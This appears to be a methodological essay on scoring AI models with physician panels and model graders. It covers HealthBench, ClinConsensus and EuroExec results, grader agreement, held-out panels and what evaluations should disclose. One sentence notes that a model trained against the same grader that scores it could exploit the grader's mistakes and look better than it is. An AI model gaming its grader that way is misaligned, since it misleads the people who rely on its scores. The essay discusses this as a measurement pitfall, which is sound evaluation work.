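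A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, adding points for good features and subtracting them for faults. The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for another version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of insulin injections. Four criteria, such as explaining how to monitor her safety, are worth a total of 22 points, and inventing clinical information subtracts 8. An answer that meets all four but invents a clinical detail would score 14 ÷ 22, or 0.64.

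HealthBench's consensus subset covers 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which describe important behaviour on which physicians strongly agreed. Agreeing on a criterion is easier than agreeing on whether an answer meets it. HealthBench's physicians split on whether an answer met the criterion in 22.5% of cases, all of which involve these 34 criteria.

OpenAI used the same physicians' decisions to check its grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* notes that the grader's macro-F1 was 0.709. The grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. A rough calculation supports this, since two physicians who each say yes to 77% of cases and disagree on 22% would have a macro-F1 of 0.69, close to the grader's. Their score would be lower than the 0.772 in *ClinConsensus*, even though raw agreement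 is almost the same, because macro-F1 falls when one verdict is much more common. A developer therefore shouldn't compare macro-F1 between tests without knowing how common each verdict is.

Similar agreement with physicians does not guarantee similar scores. Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with a smaller grader, GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Part of the test | Published score | Score with GPT-4o-mini as grader |
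|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | All | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | All | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| o3 | All (250 conversations in the rerun) | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hard (250 conversations in the rerun) | 0.02 | 0.205 |

The smaller grader seems to raise low scores and reduce high ones, which would make models look more alike than they are. Sampling explains some of the differences, but o3's score fell by more than four times its standard error of 0.021. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians and marked only 36.9% of criteria as met. Rankings changed less than scores. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with a grader trained on physicians' decisions, four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

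OpenAI now reports scores on a harder version, HealthBench Professional, which covers work that clinicians do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores from September 2026, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

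Astra's HealthBench results are provisional. OpenAI revised them on 22 September because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also built the test, ran the competitors' models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, so a lead of two or three points needs independent confirmation.

### Why experts pass one test and fail another

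Experts solved 92.4% of the EuroExec questions they answered, far more than any model. On HealthBench, physicians without AI assistance scored 0.13. When they could see answers from April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone (0.49). On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, and a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

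The people who wrote EuroExec's human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew exactly what the judges would look for. Physicians answering a HealthBench question presumably did not, so this contrast may have little to do with the experts' skill. The physicians in *ClinConsensus* seem to have been in the same position as HealthBench's. They came from leading hospitals, but their answers to 285 cases met only 34% of the criteria when independent colleagues judged them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI also concedes that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies.

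The choice of questions also affects how models compare with experts. EuroExec revised each question or its checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average. Zheng and colleagues dropped cases on which three earlier models did well. About a third of HealthBench Professional comes from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses. Such filters leave room for scores to improve, but they also lower the scores of any model that resembles the ones used for filtering, and no equivalent filter was applied to the human experts.

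In a fairer comparison, one group of experts would write the questions and checklists, a second would answer without seeing the checklists, and a third would judge the answers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* describes an OpenAI comparison that separated the last two roles. One group of doctors wrote replies, and another rated them lower than replies from GPT-5.5 Instant on accuracy, communication and completeness. The judges reviewed 3,500 replies, but OpenAI has not published the results for outside review.

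### Keeping the test separate from the training

To measure how much of a model's improvement comes from learning the habits of the experts who trained it, a developer has to have both those experts and a held-out panel judge the starting and trained models blind. Suppose the five physicians whose votes trained a model accept 60% of the starting model's answers and 75% of the trained model's, while a held-out panel accepts 55% and 63%. The held-out panel is stricter, so comparing 75% with 63% would exaggerate the effect of those habits. The developer should instead compare the gains, which are 15 points with the first panel and 8 with the second. Nearly half of the apparent improvement therefore came from learning the first panel's habits.

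Shared rubrics cause a similar problem, and using new questions does not always solve it. A developer could train on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and test on the other 1,000, but the same 34 consensus criteria would recur in both sets. The model could raise its score by learning to satisfy those criteria in any conversation. Models already meet recurring criteria more often. In *ClinConsensus*, they met 60.2% of general criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of criteria about the clinical content of a particular case. Reporting the two scores separately would show which kind had improved.

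If the same grader supplies both the reward and the test score, a model that learns to exploit the grader's mistakes will appear to improve, as would have happened with the weak grader that Mahmoud and colleagues tested.

A test set can share experts or cases with the training set even when it covers new models. Zheng and colleagues trained their grader on physicians' decisions about 12 models and tested it on 11 others. Its macro-F1 was 0.844 against the first group of physicians and 0.808 against the second, compared with 0.782 and 0.771 before training. This is good evidence that the grader works on new models. But the researchers held out only the models, so the grader may have learned these physicians' habits or the details of these cases, and could do worse with other physicians or cases.

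A held-out panel from the same profession as the training panel can also make the same mistakes. Recruiting from other hospitals or countries helps, and so does including some cases whose outcome is known. Using the panel to choose between versions of a model also makes it a less independent test of the chosen version. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors, with a standard error of one percentage point, the highest-scoring version will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is.

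### How many experts per item

As in checks during training, one expert per item gives the most precise mean score for a fixed number of judgements. If experts' errors are independent, the uncertainty in the model's mean score has two parts:

variance of the mean score = item variance ÷ number of items + residual variance ÷ number of judgements

The item variance measures how much items differ in the score they deserve. The residual variance measures how much a single judgement differs from the score its item deserves. Suppose the item variance is 0.03, the residual variance is 0.15, and the developer can pay for 3,000 judgements.

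| Experts per item | Items | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | √(0.03 ÷ 3,000 + 0.15 ÷ 3,000) = 0.0077 |
| 3 | 1,000 | √(0.03 ÷ 1,000 + 0.15 ÷ 3,000) = 0.0089 |
| 5 | 600 | √(0.03 ÷ 600 + 0.15 ÷ 3,000) = 0.0100 |

The second term is the same in every row, because the number of judgements does not change. Asking more experts about each item only reduces the number of items. With five experts per item, the developer would need 5,000 judgements to match the precision of 3,000 judgements with one expert per item.

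The variances in this example resemble HealthBench's, but HealthBench's leftover variance includes real differences between answers. Moving those differences into the item variance makes it roughly 0.07 and leaves roughly 0.11 as leftover variance. The standard error is still 0.0077 with one expert per item, but it rises to 0.0124 with five, which strengthens the case for one expert.

Paying several experts to label each item is worthwhile when the developer needs to measure how much experts disagree, or needs reliable labels for individual items, for example to check a grader. A random sample of a few hundred items may be enough for either purpose.

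The number of people on the panel has a separate effect, which can be larger. The leniency of HealthBench's physicians had a variance of 0.0043. If five such physicians share the 3,000 judgements equally, their leniency adds 0.0043 ÷ 5 to the variance of the mean, and the standard error rises from 0.0077 to 0.030. With fifty physicians, it is 0.012. These figures treat the panel as a sample of the profession. When the same people judge two models, their leniency mostly cancels out of the difference between the scores.

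To check the effect of leniency, Arnal and colleagues recalculated the share of questions solved using only the 10 most severe judges, then only the 10 most lenient. The ranking of the models stayed the same, except that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were nearly tied under the severe judges. Even with the lenient judges, the best models solved only slightly more than half of the questions, less than the 56.9% Fable 5 achieved with the whole panel. This can happen because the researchers defined leniency by the 1-to-5 scores, while the share solved also depends on the checklist. The two groups also judged largely different questions. The check supports the ranking but provides little evidence about how high the scores should be, and it cannot detect a mistake that severe and lenient judges share.

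The same study suggests how many questions a ranking needs. Arnal and colleagues drew random subsets of their questions and tested whether each model's lead over the next was statistically significant. With 100 questions, the median p-value for every pair was below 0.01, though for the closest pair up to half of the subsets could miss that threshold.

### Does expert agreement limit a model's score?

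The highest score that a model could achieve depends on why the experts disagree, as the 71.4% agreement in the study by Lv and colleagues illustrated. Developers sometimes treat the agreement between experts as this limit. A short calculation gives the true limit for the two extreme cases.

If experts slip independently and each picks the better report with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

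p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714, so p = 0.827

If three experts are each right with probability p = 0.827, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 0.92. A perfect model therefore matches the majority on about 92% of pairs and a single expert on 82.7%.

If experts instead always agree on a share s of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, then s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.714, so s is 42.8%. No model can predict the majority better than chance on the other 57.2%, where it would match half the time on average, so the best possible match rate is 42.8% + 28.6%, or 71.4%.

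Both explanations predict that 57% of three-expert votes will be unanimous, but they predict different results with five experts.

| Vote | If experts slip independently | If some pairs split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 39% | 46% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 18% |
| 3 to 2 | 20% | 36% |

When five experts vote on each pair, many four-to-one splits suggest that individual experts made mistakes, while many three-to-two splits suggest that the experts really disagree. Panels will usually show both. With a few hundred such pairs, a developer could tell which explanation is closer and whether a model at 66% could still improve much.

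A grader can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other, so agreement among experts isn't a ceiling. The trained grader in *ClinConsensus* matched each group of physicians better than the groups matched each other. In *EuroExec*, Kendall's τ between the rankings of a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and those of individual experts was 0.47 to 0.51, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the model giving strong competitors higher scores than the experts did and weak ones lower scores. But Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, so spreading the scores out can't raise it unless that breaks ties. A simpler explanation is that the model made fewer random errors than a single expert. That doesn't make it a good substitute for the panel, because it judged that Mistral Large met 27.2% of requirements, while the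 experts put the figure at 37.8%.

### Comparing a grader with the experts it would replace

A developer who wants to know whether a grader is as good as another expert needs to compare both with the same standard. Using the panel's mean score as that standard favours the experts, because each expert's own score is part of it. If three experts have independent errors of equal size, each expert's score is a third closer to the panel's mean than to the mean of the other two.

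Leave-one-out comparison measures each expert against the mean of the others. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used it for a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women in India. Three medical professionals scored 59 answers from 1 (best) to 3, though only 18 answers had scores from all three. A language model scored the same answers.

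| | Correctness | Communication | Suitability for local users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between an expert and the others | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Mean distance between the grader and the experts | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Weighted kappa, expert with expert | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Weighted kappa, grader with experts | 0.31 | 0.045 | 0.34 |

The grader looks like another expert when measured by distance, but it does clearly worse on correctness when measured by kappa. The experts' mean score for correctness was 1.32, so most answers were close to the best mark. A grader that gave every answer the same good score would therefore seldom be far off, and kappa takes account of this. The comparison by distance also favours the grader slightly, because the mean of three experts is a steadier target than the mean of two. An equally accurate grader would look about 6% closer than an expert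 for that reason alone. Jha and colleagues used the grader to compare versions of the chatbot and relied on clinicians for the final check of safety.

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, turns this comparison into a decision. It removes one expert at a time and compares both that expert and the grader with the remaining experts on every item. Suppose the grader is closer to the other four physicians on 20 of 100 answers, the removed physician is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The grader is then at least as close as the removed physician on 75% of answers, and the physician is at least as close as the grader on 80%.

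The test gives the grader an allowance because experts cost more. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, the grader has to be reliably above 80% − 20% = 60%. Its 75% is about 2.2 standard errors above that, which would be significant at the usual 5% level before any correction for testing several physicians. The grader passes overall if it beats at least half of the experts in this way. It would have lost to this physician without the allowance, so a developer who reports a pass should also report the allowance. The other experts' judgements are always the standard, so a grader does better on the test if it makes the same mistakes they do.

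### Scoring against all the votes

On the headache question, a grader scored against the majority label gets the same credit for giving answer A a 51% chance of winning the vote as for giving it 99%. The developer can instead ask the grader to predict the share of physicians who will prefer A, and score that prediction against every vote. One way is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the votes, with a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. If 60% prefer A, a prediction of q scores

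0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

If three of five physicians prefer answer A, a grader's prediction that a physician will prefer A can be scored by its average squared error against the five votes, with lower scores being better. A prediction of 60% scores 0.24, the best possible for this panel, and a prediction of 100% scores 0.40. The 0.24 comes from the physicians' disagreement and the other 0.16 from the grader's overconfidence, so a developer can tell a hard question from a bad grader. The score should be averaged over many items because small panels vary by chance. If 60% of all physicians prefer A, a panel of five will vote exactly three to two for A only about 35% of the time.

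Counting every vote still assumes that each vote expresses a definite opinion. A physician who has to choose between A and B may find both acceptable and pick one almost at random. Luke Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, and in 2025 they proposed letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Suppose two of the three physicians who chose A would also accept B, and both of those who chose B would also accept A. Then all five accept A and four accept B, so the panel is less divided than the vote suggests. A grader that prefers B contradicts three of the five forced choices, but only one physician thinks it is wrong.

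If most physicians accept both answers, the developer has little reason to train the policy towards one of them.

### What to disclose

A reader can judge an expert evaluation only if the developer reports how it was done. A full report would include:

- the experts' qualifications and years of experience, how the developer recruited and paid them, and any ties they have to the developer
- how the developer chose the questions, including any filter that removed questions that models answered well
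- who wrote the questions, the rubrics and any human answers, and whether any of these people also judged answers or supplied training data
- which criteria and graders the training and the test have in common
- what the judges knew about the source of each answer, and how often they could guess it
- the number of experts, items and experts per item, with a standard error that allows for differences between experts as well as between items
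- every judgement with an anonymous identifier for the expert, or at least the raw agreement, how common each verdict was and how often each split of votes occurred
- the pooling rule, the treatment of ties, and the results with the most severe and most lenient judges
- the grader's exact version and instructions, the share of criteria it accepts compared with the experts' share, and a leave-one-out comparison
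- how many versions of the model the developer tried on the panel before choosing one, and any later corrections to the scores
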